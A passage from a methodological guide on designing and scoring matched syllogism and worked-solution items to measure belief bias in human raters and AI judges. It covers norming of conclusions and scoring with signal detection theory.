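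Difficulty is harder to match. In the problems built by Chen and colleagues, the models' average accuracy was 8.0 points lower when a problem used modus tollens ("If P, then Q. Not Q. So not P") and 5.7 points higher when it used modus ponens ("If P, then Q. P. So Q"), with the number of inferences held fixed. If a writer used modus tollens mainly for unbelievable conclusions, evaluators would seem biased when they only found that pattern harder. Using the same valid pattern and the same invalid pattern for both believable and unbelievable conclusions removes this problem. The valid pattern may still be easier than the invalid one, but that matters less because the developer can measure the effect of belief within each pattern.

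Some imbalances will remain. Many raters would accept "all fish are sea creatures" because it is close to the truth, while "all mammals are sea creatures" is obviously false. The writer therefore needs many sets of four on different subjects, with imbalances in different directions.

The sets should also use several pairs of argument patterns. In the whale arguments, both premises end in "sea creatures" only when the argument is invalid, and an evaluator could learn this as a shortcut. The premises also both end in "sea creatures" in this valid argument: "All whales are sea creatures. No mammals are sea creatures. So no whales are mammals."

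Finally, the developer randomises the order. Someone who sees both arguments about whales and mammals in a row will notice the switched premise, and comparing two arguments is easier than judging one alone. Lampinen and colleagues avoided this by giving each person only one syllogism, but screening an individual takes many answers. As a compromise, the developer can show each evaluator one version per subject. With 20 subjects, this takes four lists, each with five items from every combination, and each subject appears in a different combination on each list. An AI judge can see all four versions if each comes in a fresh conversation.

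Published examples aren't always matched this closely. Bertolazzi, Pezzelle and Bernardi (2025), in *How Language Models Conflate Logical Validity with Plausibility*, built 1,280 syllogisms from ten groups of related terms, such as labradors, dogs and canines. The set covers all 64 types of syllogism and is balanced between plausible and implausible conclusions. They illustrate the four combinations with one argument each. Both invalid examples contain the word "no" and neither valid example does, so a reader could sort them correctly by that word alone. The premises are all true when the conclusion is plausible, and at least one is false when it isn't, so a rater who accepted only sound arguments would seem to have belief bias. These four arguments are only illustrations from a much larger set, but they show how easy it is to include such clues by accident.

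### Why the set needs all four combinations

Let q be the share of conflict items in a set. An evaluator who answers "valid" whenever the conclusion is believable gets every congruent item right and every conflict item wrong, for a score of 1 − q. An evaluator who always answers against belief scores q. Following belief therefore scores 80% when q is 0.2, and going against belief scores 80% when q is 0.8. q must be 0.5 for neither strategy to beat a coin toss. Mixing the strategies doesn't help in that case, because following belief on a randomly chosen share p of the items scores p(1 − q) + (1 − p)q on average, which is 0.5 for every p when q is 0.5.

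The physics solutions from the first section fit this formula. Their q was about 0.1, so an evaluator that only checked answers could score 90%.

A set with q = 0.5 also needs half of its arguments to be valid and half of its conclusions to be believable. If the set had 50 valid arguments with believable conclusions and 50 valid arguments with unbelievable ones, q would be 0.5, but an evaluator who always answered "valid" would score 100%. If it had 50 valid and 50 invalid arguments, all with believable conclusions, q would still be 0.5 and half of the arguments would be valid, but an evaluator who judged by believability would give the same answers as one who always answered "valid".

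These three conditions fix the share of each type of item. Let a be the share of valid believable items, b the share of valid unbelievable ones, and c the share of invalid believable ones. Then a + b = ½, a + c = ½ and b + c = ½. Adding the first two equations and subtracting the third gives 2a = ½, so a = ¼. Then b and c are also ¼, which leaves ¼ for invalid unbelievable items.

At least one public set comes close to this. Task 11 of SemEval 2026, a competition in language processing, asked teams to build systems that judge the validity of syllogisms regardless of their plausibility. Akinfaderin and Diallo (2026) report in *FregeLogic at SemEval 2026 Task 11* that the task's 960 items included 240 valid believable, 240 valid unbelievable, 234 invalid believable and 246 invalid unbelievable syllogisms. A judge who called every believable syllogism valid and every unbelievable one invalid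 would get 486 right, or 50.6%, and one who always answered "valid" would get exactly half right.

### A set with only one combination

Nguyen, Tachibana and colleagues (2025) created 5,000 Japanese syllogisms for *BIS Reasoning 1.0* to test whether language models accept conclusions that follow logically but conflict with common beliefs. All 5,000 are valid and have unbelievable conclusions, so the right answer is always "yes". An evaluator that always answered "yes" would score 100%, as would one that always answered against belief. An evaluator that always answered "no" or always followed belief would score zero.

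Nguyen and colleagues report that one Japanese model scored 11.06%, "significantly below the 50% chance level", and take this as a sign that the model favours believable conclusions even when they do not follow. The test set cannot show this, because it contains no believable conclusions and no invalid arguments. Nor is 50% a useful baseline. A coin toss would score about that, but answering "valid" every time would score 100%.

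A low score on valid syllogisms with false conclusions could come from belief bias, a habit of answering "no", or an objection to the false premise that each of these syllogisms must contain. The standard prompt asked whether the conclusion follows logically from the premises, but did not say to assume that the premises are true. Low scores could also come from missing answers, since Nguyen and colleagues mention that some of the earlier models kept reasoning until they hit the length limit and never gave a final answer.

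High scores are hard to interpret too. GPT-5-mini's 99.72% may well reflect correct reasoning nearly every time, but a strong tendency to say "yes" would produce the same score.

This also limits what the set can show about instructions. Nguyen and colleagues took 100 syllogisms that GPT-4o had got wrong and retried them with different prompts. Asking for step-by-step reasoning corrected 87 of the answers, and a warning about possible conflicts with belief, combined with a request to focus strictly on logic, corrected 76. Repeating the original prompt corrected only 5, but a more polite wording of it corrected 65, which weakens the evidence that explicit instructions help. Every correction was a change to "yes", so the prompts may have improved the model's reasoning or only made it more likely to answer "yes". Testing the same prompts on invalid arguments would help to separate these explanations.

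The syllogisms could still supply a quarter of a crossed set. Each would need three new arguments: an invalid one for the same conclusion, and a valid and an invalid one for a believable conclusion. Doing this for every syllogism would take 15,000 new arguments, but a screening set needs far fewer.

### Conditional arguments

The same method works for arguments with "if". The valid pattern is "If P, then Q. P. So Q", and reversing the conditional gives the invalid pattern "If Q, then P. P. So Q". With P as "whales have gills" and Q as "whales are mammals", the valid argument is "If whales have gills, then whales are mammals. Whales have gills. So whales are mammals." Replacing "mammals" with "fish" gives the versions with a false conclusion. Since whales don't have gills, every version has a false premise.

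The item writer can't be sure how many premises a given evaluator will think are false, because evaluators may not judge "if" statements by the rules of standard propositional logic. Under those rules, "If whales have gills, then whales are mammals" is true because whales don't have gills. Many people would call it false or odd, because gills have nothing to do with being a mammal. Many people also read "if" as "if and only if" in some contexts, which makes the invalid pattern valid. Explaining in the instructions how to read "if" helps, but it makes the task more like a logic exam.

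Longer arguments are harder, and the number of inferences seems to matter more than the number of words. Chen and colleagues chained up to seven inferences in their main set. DeepSeek R1, one of the stronger models they tested, got 90.0% right on problems with one to three inferences and 68.0% on those with six or seven. In a separate experiment, they lengthened problems by adding irrelevant premises, and the average accuracy of six models changed by only 0.3 points. Padding may still tire human raters, so it makes sense to match items on both word count and number of inferences, with priority given to inferences.

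### Short prose arguments

A writer can also put the whale arguments into ordinary prose. The argument "Whales spend their whole lives at sea. Every creature that lives at sea is a mammal, so whales must be mammals too" is valid. Changing the middle claim to "every mammal lives at sea" makes it invalid. Swapping "mammal" for "fish" in either version again makes the conclusion false.

Prose makes it easier for readers to bring in outside knowledge. A reader may remember that whales breathe air and feed their young milk, and use these facts to repair the invalid argument about mammals. No such facts are available for the argument about fish. Charitable readers will then accept more invalid arguments when the conclusion is true, which looks like belief bias. The writer also has to match the tone across versions, since a confident "must" or a mention of experts could make one version more persuasive.

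Two people can check such items by independently listing the premises they think each argument relies on. If the lists differ, the writer should reword or drop the item. The four versions should differ only in the sentences that change the argument's validity or conclusion.

### Worked solutions

A false starting point in a worked solution, such as a number the solver copied wrongly, is equivalent to a false premise. An example problem is "A train moving at constant speed covers 180 km in 3 hours. How far does it go in 5 hours?" The right answer is 300 km.

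| | Right answer | Wrong answer |
|---|---|---|
| Steps follow | It covers 180 km in 3 hours. 180 ÷ 3 = 60. 60 × 5 = 300. | It covers 120 km in 3 hours. 120 ÷ 3 = 40. 40 × 5 = 200. |
| Steps do not follow | It covers 180 km in 3 hours. 180 ÷ 3 = 50. 50 × 5 = 300. | It covers 180 km in 3 hours. 180 ÷ 3 = 50. 50 × 5 = 200. |

Most teachers would mark the top right solution wrong, so the instructions must tell evaluators to judge only whether each step follows from the lines before it. The writer could include a copying error in every version so that the starting points match. For example, a solver who miscopied the problem as 360 km in 6 hours would still reach 300.

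Both flawed solutions contain two arithmetic mistakes. The version with the right answer normally needs two, because a single mistake usually changes the answer and a second has to change it back. The writer also puts two in the version with the wrong answer, because if it had only one, its flaws would be harder to find than those in the other version, which would hide some of the bias the developer wants to measure.

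Strict entailment no longer works as the standard of validity here. The answer of 300 km follows from the facts in the problem, so any argument from those facts to that answer is valid, however bad the steps in between. In pure mathematics, a true theorem follows from any premises because it cannot be false. Under strict entailment, then, no argument for a true theorem can be invalid, although bad proofs of true theorems are common. The answer key has to depend instead on whether each step uses an accepted rule, and experts can disagree about how much a single step may skip.

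### Writing the items by hand, from templates or with a model

Handwritten items tend to read naturally, but they may contain clues to the correct answer. Chen and colleagues gave GPT-4 the questions from several logic datasets without the premises. It got 40.0% right on FOLIO, which people wrote using Wikipedia pages, and 52.1% on LogiQA 2.0, which comes from Chinese civil service exams. Guessing would get 33.3% and 25%, respectively. Chen and colleagues think that writers unintentionally make the correct answer agree with reality. The four-way design makes this less likely because each conclusion has to appear in both a valid and an invalid argument.

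Handwritten items also need a thorough review. For their Japanese set, Nguyen and colleagues first reviewed 10% of the syllogisms and gave the writers feedback, then reviewed the whole set. They found duplicates, ambiguous premises and arguments that broke the rules of syllogisms.

Templates make large sets easy to generate. In *Mitigating Content Effects on Reasoning in Language Models Through Fine-Grained Activation Steering*, Valentino, Kim and colleagues (2025) generated about 16,000 arguments by filling syllogism patterns with nouns from WordNet, a database that records, for example, that an apple is a kind of fruit. Because the pattern behind each argument is known, the program can label the arguments automatically. In *HABIB_TAZ at SemEval-2026 Task 11* (2026), a competition team chose a rule-based generator for its training data to avoid "the noise of LLM-augmented data".

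One strange example from Valentino and colleagues concludes that "some apples are institutions". The conclusion follows from its two premises, which both begin with "all", only if apples exist, so the argument's validity label depends on the rule about existential import. Automatic labels can be wrong for other reasons too. When Chen and colleagues checked all 7,000 of their generated problems with truth tables, 28 labels disagreed with the tables.

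Varied wording makes template items more natural but harder to check. One item in the SemEval set says "There are no humans that are not made of glass" instead of "All humans are made of glass". Akinfaderin and Diallo used language models to translate the items into logic, then a solver to decide whether they were valid. On its own, this method correctly classified 97.6% of the invalid syllogisms but only 52.2% of the valid ones. A translation mistake nearly always makes a valid argument invalid but rarely makes an invalid one valid, so when a check like this rejects an item labelled valid, the translation may well be wrong. Keeping the original logical form with each item is safer than reconstructing it from the English.

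Language models can write more varied prose than templates, but Chen and colleagues considered the models too unreliable for generating deductive problems because they ignored instructions, made things up and produced invalid logic. Newer models will probably make fewer such mistakes, but even a rare wrong label could disqualify a good rater. It makes sense for a program to choose the pattern, terms and label, and for a model to write only the wording. A second person or a different model can then translate the finished text back into a pattern without seeing the original, and an expert can examine any mismatch. The developer should also check that the invalid arguments don't sound more hesitant or clumsy than the valid ones.

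### Testing the set with only the conclusions

However the developer produces the items, a useful check is to hide the premises and have a model guess from each conclusion whether its argument is valid. This conclusion-only baseline must score exactly 50% on a matched set, because each conclusion appears once in a valid argument and once in an invalid one, and a fixed rule that sees only the conclusion gives the same answer both times. A different score means that the set has lost some of its pairs or that someone has worded a conclusion differently in its two arguments.

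If the set is not matched in pairs, the baseline should be close to chance, allowing for luck. On 200 items, about 95% of random guessers would score between 43% and 57%.

It is best to check whether answers can be guessed without the premises by training a simple classifier as well as asking a language model. Chen and colleagues did both with their own problems, whose answers are true, false or uncertain. GPT-4 got 33.7% right without the premises, almost exactly chance, so the problems seemed to be free of clues. But a classifier trained on the statements alone got 63.2%. The generator had put nearly all the true and false statements, but only 37.9% of the uncertain ones, inside a phrase such as "The claim that … holds true". The classifier could learn this pattern from thousands of examples, but GPT-4 could hardly have guessed it from general knowledge.

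A developer who trains a classifier on a matched set should put all the versions about one subject in either the training data or the test data. If two arguments for the same conclusion are split between them, the classifier may learn from the valid one that the conclusion goes with "valid" and then misclassify the invalid one. Its score could fall well below 50% and hide a real clue in the wording.

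A conclusion-only baseline can't detect clues that depend on the premises. In the problems from Chen and colleagues, true and false statements always repeated something from the premises, while uncertain ones came from outside them. A simple rule based on this overlap and on negation words got 71.8% right without any reasoning. The developer should therefore also train one classifier on the premises alone and another on the words of the whole argument with their order removed. On the whale arguments, the classifier without word order would score 50%, because the valid and invalid versions contain exactly the same words.

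## Fitting the items to the people or models being tested

A set of items can pass all of these checks and still create no conflict, because belief and logic conflict only when the evaluator disbelieves the conclusion of a valid argument or believes the conclusion of an invalid one. Whether a conclusion is true doesn't reliably show whether people believe it. Many false conclusions are widely believed, like the earlier one that bananas grow on trees. A developer who sorted items by truth would treat a valid argument for that conclusion as a conflict item for everyone, and would credit raters with following the logic when they may simply have agreed with the conclusion.

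### The same argument for liberals and conservatives

People disagree about whether many political conclusions are true, so arguments for them can't be sorted by the truth of the conclusion. *Political ideology and environmentalism impair logical reasoning* (Keller, Hazelaar and colleagues, 2023) reports four studies in which people judged whether a conclusion necessarily followed from two premises. One liberal conclusion was that all gun control reduces the number of mass shootings. Whether an argument for that conclusion is a congruent or a conflict item depends on the participant's view of it.

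The third study had 439 participants in the United States. The table gives the share of correct answers at the two ends of the political scale.

| | Very liberal (43 people) | Very conservative (39 people) |
|---|---|---|
| Valid, liberal conclusion | 87% (congruent) | 74% (conflict) |
| Invalid, liberal conclusion | 40% (conflict) | 59% (congruent) |
| Valid, conservative conclusion | 74% (conflict) | 91% (congruent) |
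| Invalid, conservative conclusion | 52% (congruent) | 40% (conflict) |

In every row, the group for which the items were congruent did better. The two groups scored 69% and 72% on arguments without political content, so a difference in general skill probably doesn't explain the gap. Both groups are small, but the analysis of all 439 participants found the same pattern.

Suppose a developer had treated the liberal conclusions as believable for everyone and measured belief bias as accuracy on congruent items minus accuracy on conflict items. The very liberal participants would show a bias of 12.5 points, and the very conservative ones would show −18, as if they were biased against their own beliefs. The whole sample would show a bias of 4.5, and the developer might conclude that belief hardly mattered.

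Other researchers have found this ideological belief bias with different people and materials. In *(Ideo)Logical Reasoning*, Gampa, Wojcik and colleagues (2019) gave 16 political syllogisms to 924 visitors to a psychology website. In two further studies, they gave four arguments in more conversational language to 1,489 visitors to another site and to a nationally representative sample of 1,109 Americans, from which they had screened out moderates. Politics affected the judgments in all three studies, though less in the representative sample. Dolan (2022), in *New research demonstrates that political ideology can taint logical reasoning*, reports that Aspernäs, Erlandsson and Nilsson found a similar bias among 1,005 Swedish adults, who first practised on syllogisms and were told to disregard their beliefs about the content.

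The conversational arguments in the American studies have a flaw that a screening set should avoid. In one of them, a fictional judge believes two premises and therefore "concludes" something about abortion. That does not strictly follow, because people often fail to draw the conclusions their beliefs support. Participants got only 53% and 56% of these arguments right, barely better than chance. Large samples can still reveal an average bias in such data, but a screener could learn almost nothing about one candidate from four such items.

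Participants might also have understood the logic but answered "correct" to support their own side. Keller and colleagues tested this in their third study by offering a random half of the people 10 cents for each right answer, enough to double their pay. Those people averaged 16.3 correct answers out of 24, compared with 15.8 for the others, a difference that could easily be due to chance. Their bias on political arguments was no smaller. This makes it less likely that participants deliberately favored their own side, although 10 cents may be too little to change the answer of somebody who cares about abortion.

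### Why a political label is not enough

Asking raters about their politics only partly reveals which conclusions they believe. In the second study by Keller and colleagues, the correlation between people's general ideology and their position on single topics ranged from 0.50 to 0.72, even though the researchers had picked topics that divide the parties.

A general measure of people's attitudes can fail to predict which arguments they will misjudge. In *Prior beliefs impair logical reasoning about syllogisms on sexual violence*, Aslanov, Tobar-Henríquez and Guerra gave 104 people 24 syllogisms on that subject in Spanish. Half of the conclusions condemned the violence, and half excused it or blamed victims. The researchers expected participants' scores on a standard 22-item sexism questionnaire to predict their errors, but the scores did not. Instead, the more a participant agreed with a particular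 conclusion, the more likely they were to accept the argument for it, whether or not it was valid.

That second analysis was exploratory, and the participants rated the conclusions after judging the arguments, which may have influenced their ratings. But its result fits what the American researchers, Gampa and colleagues, found. According to *When Political Ideology Undermines Logical Reasoning*, an article about their work from the Society for Personality and Social Psychology, agreement with the conclusions entirely explained the bias of both liberals and conservatives.

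One side can also favor its own conclusions over the opposing ones more strongly than the other side does. In the representative American sample, liberals agreed with the liberal conclusions only 0.39 points more than with the conservative ones, while conservatives agreed with the conservative conclusions 1.48 points more than with the liberal ones. (The exact figure of 1.48 is doubtful because it falls outside the confidence interval printed beside it.) Gampa and colleagues therefore decline to say which side is more biased. Liberals could have looked less biased merely because these items gave them less to disagree with.

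In two experiments by Calvillo, Swan and Rutchick (2019), liberals accepted more of the liberal conclusions and conservatives more of the conservative ones, but participants overall accepted more of the liberal ones. This overall difference might reflect who took part, or the liberal conclusions might have been more believable to everyone. Ratings of the conclusions without the arguments would help to distinguish these explanations.

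### Rating the conclusions without the arguments

Norming starts with a separate sample of people from the same pool as the evaluators. If a developer plans to hire nurses through a particular contractor, nurses from that contractor should rate the conclusions. They see each conclusion on its own and rate it from 0 (certainly false) to 100 (certainly true).

A separate sample rates the conclusions because rating a conclusion could affect how a person later judges the argument for it, and judging the argument could affect the rating. In their first study, Keller and colleagues asked participants about their ideology a week before showing them the syllogisms, so that participants would be less likely to connect the two. A developer who needs ratings from the evaluators themselves can use the same delay.

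A better rule than using the average rating is to keep a conclusion as believable if at least 90% of raters put it above 75, and as unbelievable if at least 90% put it below 25. The average can hide disagreement. An average of 50 could mean that everyone is unsure, in which case the conclusion won't sway their judgments of validity, or that half of the raters are certain it is true and half are certain it is false. An average of 80 could include one person in five who is certain the conclusion is false. The cut-offs are a matter of judgment, but the developer should choose them before seeing the ratings.

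The number of raters needed depends on the precision required. If 45 out of 50 raters find a conclusion believable, the 95% confidence interval for the whole pool is about 79% to 96%. If the true figure were 79%, about one evaluator in five would not find the conclusion believable, and would therefore face a different kind of item from the one the developer intended. With 180 out of 200, the interval narrows to 85% to 93%. Using 200 raters is practical for a large programme because each person can rate dozens of conclusions in a sitting.

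Choosing the best conclusions from a long list makes them look better than they are, because some of them got extreme ratings by luck. A new sample should rate the chosen conclusions again.

### Measuring difficulty separately

The ratings show the direction in which belief biases people's judgments, but not how hard the reasoning is. To measure that, the developer gives people the same argument patterns with content about which they have no beliefs. Politically neutral content isn't enough, because it can still produce belief bias. For their second and third studies, Keller and colleagues wrote politically neutral syllogisms with plainly true or false conclusions, such as "all steel hammers are hard" or "all steel hammers are soft". In the third study, people correctly classified 92% of the valid syllogisms when the conclusion was true and 74% when it was false. They correctly classified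 40% of the invalid ones when the conclusion was true and 67% when it was false.

Using only invented terms avoids this problem. One of the Swedish items was about whether something called "knthzor" could participate in "Umpt". Like the nonsense words discussed earlier, invented terms can make people slightly more likely to answer "valid", so the results are best used to compare argument patterns with each other.

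An argument pattern can be too hard to be useful. Participants in the first study by Keller and colleagues got 95% of the valid neutral arguments right but only 44% of the invalid ones, and 37 of the 178 people who finished had marked every conclusion as correct. If most people accept an invalid pattern even when its content is neutral, a believable conclusion can't raise acceptance much further. A developer might keep only patterns that 60% to 90% of people classify correctly. A sample of 100 people estimates this percentage to within about 10 points, and a sample of 400 to within about 5.

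### Items that work differently in different groups

Test designers say an item has differential item functioning if people from different groups who are equally skilled at reasoning have different chances of answering it correctly. For example, an argument about cricket might confuse raters who have never watched the game, and "some" may suggest "not all" more strongly to some speakers than to others.

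To check whether an item is unfair to one group, the researcher first sorts people into bands by skill, for example by their score on arguments with invented content, and then compares how often the two groups answer the item correctly within each band. If raters from one country do worse on the cricket argument in every band, the item is probably at fault. Comparing the groups' raw scores would not reveal this, because one group might reason better.

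Belief bias itself produces this kind of gap between groups. Very liberal and very conservative participants did about equally well on the neutral arguments, but differed by 13 points on valid arguments for liberal conclusions and by 19 points on invalid ones. A developer who removed every item with a gap between groups would therefore remove political conflict items that are working as intended. The first step is instead to drop conclusions that the groups rate differently. The developer can then look for gaps that remain among people who hold the same belief about the conclusion. A remaining gap could come from wording, but it could also mean that one group is more easily swayed by belief, so someone has to read the item and find a plausible cause before removing it. The other three arguments about the same subject should then be removed too, to keep the set balanced.

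Checking whether an item favors one of two equally skilled groups takes more people than the ratings do. Suppose 70% of one group and 60% of the other answer an item correctly. A researcher needs about 350 people in each group for an 80% chance of detecting that difference at the usual 5% significance level. Checking 40 items at that level also produces about two false alarms on average when no item favors either group.

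Dropping divisive conclusions excludes issues such as climate change and asylum, where the Swedish study found the clearest bias. A set restricted to topics like whales and hammers doesn't test raters on anything they care about. For screening, the restriction is probably still worthwhile, because asking job candidates for their political views is intrusive and may be unlawful in some places. For calibration, the developer can keep divisive conclusions and label each item by what the individual rater believes. This works well with a full matched set of four, because half of the arguments are valid whichever conclusions the rater believes.

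### Specialist raters

A cardiologist who grades medical answers will have different and stronger beliefs about drugs and arteries than the public does. General-knowledge items measure some of what the developer wants to know about this person. In the studies by Keller and colleagues, people who did well on neutral arguments also tended to do well on political ones, but liberals and conservatives with equal neutral scores still erred in opposite directions on the political arguments. Similarly, a cardiologist might reject an invalid argument about fruit but accept an equally bad one for a treatment they prescribe every day.

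The remedy is to write items in the specialist's own field and have other specialists rate the conclusions. Clinicians may disagree about a treatment much as voters disagree about gun control, and the developer should treat both kinds of conclusion the same way. Items in a specialist's field also need invented linking terms more than ordinary items do, because an expert will spot a false premise at once and can use facts a layperson doesn't know to repair an invalid argument for a true conclusion.

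Specialists are scarce, which limits the precision of the ratings. If 18 out of 20 cardiologists believe a conclusion, the confidence interval for the share of all cardiologists in the pool who believe it runs from about 70% to 97%. With so few people, it is more reliable to have each specialist being tested rate the conclusions some weeks before or after the test, mixed with enough unrelated statements that the purpose isn't obvious.

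### Asking an AI judge what it believes

The same procedure works for an AI judge, and it is easier in one respect because the model being tested can supply its own ratings. The developer can present each conclusion without its argument in a fresh conversation, where no memory of the argument can affect the answer, and should ask for the probability that the conclusion is true. Actual truth is not a safe substitute for these ratings, even though strong models know many facts. For example, a model whose training data ended before someone broke a world record may confidently name the old record holder.

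For norming, a model's stated probability only has to predict its other responses, so developers don't need to settle the dispute over whether models have beliefs in the full sense. Smolin and Wilder (2026), in *Beliefs and Behavior in Language Models*, asked models 16 questions about each of 500 cases in three areas, including whether patients had kidney disease. Some questions asked for a probability and others for a decision, such as whether to accept a bet. For the most capable models, a single number inferred from some of the answers predicted the rest well, and directly stated probabilities were fairly good measures of that number. Weaker models were much less predictable. A developer with a weak judge should therefore supplement the probability question about each conclusion with others, such as a multiple-choice one, and drop the conclusions on which the answers disagree.

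Asking for one answer per prompt is not enough, even with a strong model. In *When Agents Say One Thing and Do Another*, a 2026 paper on validating elicited beliefs, the probabilities given in repeated answers to the same prompt had an average standard deviation of about 0.10. Averaging ten answers would reduce that noise to about 0.03, but it would not reduce the effects of wording. Adding an explanation of how the answer would be scored typically moved the probabilities by 0.07 for the steadiest model setting and 0.22 for a Llama model.

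Evidence is mixed on whether models answer paraphrases consistently. In *Calibrating Semantic Uncertainty from Observable Language-Model Probabilities* (2026), answers stayed within a preset margin in at least 93.8% of cases when the wording changed but the information didn't. In *Causal Understanding by LLMs* (2025), the average correlation between a model's answers to different paraphrases was below 0.2 for all but one model. The tasks and models differed between the papers, so the developer has to measure how consistently the judge being tested answers paraphrases. Five wordings per conclusion would be a reasonable start.

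At least one of those wordings should be the negation. A model that gives a claim a probability of 0.95 should give its negation 0.05. Imel and Qi (2026), in *Do "True" and "False" Add Up to One?*, tested three small models in simulated discussions and found that the two probabilities often did not add up to one. For one model, the average sum was 1.18. The discrepancy was two to ten times larger than the change caused by a paraphrase, so a developer who tried only paraphrases could get a steady answer and still be misled. The prompts also included an earlier estimate and other agents' opinions, so the discrepancy might be smaller for bare conclusions.

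A simple correction is to average the probability the model gives the conclusion with one minus the probability it gives the negation. If a model gives 0.95 to "all whales are mammals" and 0.23 to its negation, the corrected figure is (0.95 + 0.77) ÷ 2 = 0.86, which would fall below a cut-off of 0.9. The negation has to be "not all whales are mammals" rather than "no whales are mammals", because the latter and the original could both be false. Averaging makes the two answers consistent, but a large discrepancy between them beforehand is still a good reason to drop the conclusion.

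Two conclusions that a person or model considers equally probable may still bias their judgments of validity to different degrees. *Toward a Graded Measure of Belief Stability in Large Language Models* (2026) compared beliefs to which a model gave equal probability, across 12 models and three subject areas. In 83.3% of the combinations of model and subject area, beliefs that its measure rated less stable changed more when repeatedly challenged. Firmly held beliefs plausibly also distort judgments of validity more, but the experiment did not test this.

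The developer should repeat the whole procedure whenever the model, the prompt or the amount of reasoning changes. Smolin and Wilder found that models' beliefs shift as they reason, so a probability that a judge gives immediately may not match its belief after reasoning. A new model may also hold the same beliefs as the old one, but those beliefs may affect its judgments differently. In *Understanding Syllogistic Reasoning in LLMs from Formal and Natural Language Perspectives*, the accuracy gap between congruent and conflict items ranged from under 1 point to 46.9 points across models.

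### What translation does to the norms

Translating an item can change how hard its reasoning is and how believable its conclusion is. For example, the Dutch word for whale is "walvis", literally "whale fish", which may make "all whales are fish" sound less absurd in Dutch than in English.

Results from human participants suggest that an argument's difficulty doesn't carry over reliably from one group to another. In the second study by Keller and colleagues, Americans correctly rejected 54% of the invalid neutral arguments, and German students given translations of those arguments rejected 63%. Aslanov and colleagues translated neutral arguments from the same project into Spanish, and their participants rejected only 27% of the invalid ones. The samples differed in age and recruitment as well as language, so translation is only one possible cause.

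SemEval's syllogism competition for AI models included a test in 12 languages. In *ITLC at SemEval-2026 Task 11*, Muhamad, Lopo and colleagues (2026) report that Gemini 3 Flash's content-effect score, which measures how far plausibility sways accuracy, was 2.13 in English and 4.16 on the multilingual test. The difference rests on about ten wrong answers in total, so it is weak evidence that belief bias doubled. Most of the multilingual errors were rejections of valid arguments and resembled the model's English mistakes with negative premises, so grammar may have caused more of them than belief bias did.

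Another team's results show that the effect of translation depends on the evaluator. One version of the system in *HABIB_TAZ at SemEval-2026 Task 11* had a content-effect score of 8.24 on multilingual arguments with irrelevant premises added, and 2.21 after ChatGPT translated them into English. A version trained to give the same answer across rewordings and languages scored 4.99 before translation and 5.03 after. Neither team measured how believable the conclusions were in each language, so their results can't distinguish a change in believability from a change in difficulty.

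A translated set needs new norms. Native speakers from the local pool should rate the translated conclusions and try the argument patterns with invented words that suit their language. An AI judge should give its probabilities in the language in which it will read the arguments.

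## Scoring: separating reasoning skill from the pull of belief

Once the items suit the evaluators, scoring starts from four counts, one for each combination of validity and belief. Suppose a rater judges 80 arguments, 20 from each combination, and answers "valid" this often:

| | Believable conclusion | Unbelievable conclusion |
|---|---|---|
| Valid | 18 of 20 (90%) | 11 of 20 (55%) |
| Invalid | 14 of 20 (70%) | 2 of 20 (10%) |

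The rater correctly accepted 29 valid arguments and correctly rejected 24 invalid ones, so their accuracy is 53 out of 80, or 66%.

The validity index is the share of "valid" answers on valid arguments minus the share on invalid ones. Here it is 29/40 − 16/40 = 0.325. A perfect evaluator scores 1, and one who ignores the reasoning scores about 0. On a crossed set, the validity index is accuracy on a different scale, because accuracy equals (1 + index)/2.

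The belief index is the share of "valid" answers on arguments with believable conclusions minus the share on arguments with unbelievable ones. For this rater, it is 32/40 − 13/40 = 0.475. An evaluator who judges by believability alone scores 1. A negative index means the evaluator overcorrects, for example by treating a believable conclusion as a sign of a trap. The index also equals accuracy on congruent items minus accuracy on conflict items, the measure used earlier for liberals and conservatives. This rater got 90% of the congruent items and 42.5% of the conflict items right.

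A second rater might accept 14 of the valid believable arguments, 15 of the valid unbelievable ones and 8 of each invalid kind. This rater also has an accuracy of 66% and a validity index of 0.325, but a belief index of −0.025. Both raters make 27 mistakes, but only the first rater's mistakes follow the believability of the conclusions.

### Signal detection theory

Belief could produce the first rater's pattern by changing how readily they answer "valid" or how well they tell valid arguments from invalid ones. Signal detection theory provides a separate measure of each.

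The theory assumes that each argument gives the evaluator an impression of strength. Valid arguments seem stronger on average, but some invalid arguments seem stronger than some valid ones. The evaluator answers "valid" whenever the impression exceeds a cut-off. In the simplest version, the impressions from valid and invalid arguments each follow a normal (bell-shaped) curve, and the two curves have the same width.

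Sensitivity (d′) is the distance between the centres of the two curves, measured in standard deviations. The criterion (c) is the position of the cut-off relative to the midpoint between the centres. An evaluator with a negative c accepts arguments readily, while one with a positive c needs a stronger impression before accepting them.

Both numbers come from acceptance rates. Let H be the share of valid arguments that the evaluator accepts and F the share of invalid ones. The function z converts a proportion into the point on a standard normal curve that has that proportion below it, so z(0.5) is 0, z(0.9) is 1.28 and z(0.1) is −1.28. Then

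d′ = z(H) − z(F) and c = −[z(H) + z(F)] / 2.

For the first rater, this gives:

| | H | F | Sensitivity | Criterion |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Believable conclusions | 0.90 | 0.70 | 1.28 − 0.52 = 0.76 | −(1.28 + 0.52)/2 = −0.90 |
| Unbelievable conclusions | 0.55 | 0.10 | 0.13 + 1.28 = 1.41 | −(0.13 − 1.28)/2 = 0.58 |

The rater uses a low criterion for accepting arguments with believable conclusions and a high one for arguments with unbelievable conclusions. The gap between the two criteria, 1.48, corresponds to the belief index. The rater also seems better at judging arguments with unbelievable conclusions, but this difference is much less certain.

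If an evaluator accepts all or none of the arguments in a group, as strong AI judges often will, z is infinite and the formulas fail. A common fix is to add 0.5 to the number accepted and 1 to the total, so that 20 out of 20 becomes 20.5 out of 21.

### The dispute over difference scores

Researchers traditionally calculated a third index to find out whether belief affects the quality of reasoning. They subtracted the effect of validity for believable conclusions from its effect for unbelievable ones. For the first rater, this gives (55% − 10%) − (90% − 70%) = 45 − 20 = 25 points. Researchers took a difference like this as a sign that people reason more carefully when they dislike the conclusion.

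Dube, Rotello and Heit (2010) objected that a change in the criterion alone can produce such a difference. Imagine an evaluator with a sensitivity of exactly 1 for all arguments, whose criterion is −1 for believable conclusions and 0 for unbelievable ones. Signal detection theory predicts these acceptance rates:

| | Valid | Invalid | Difference |
|---|---|---|---|
| Believable conclusions | 93% | 69% | 24 points |
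| Unbelievable conclusions | 69% | 31% | 38 points |

The evaluator tells valid from invalid arguments equally well in both rows, yet the differences are 14 points apart. When an evaluator already accepts nearly every valid argument, lowering the threshold for acceptance mostly leads it to accept more invalid ones.

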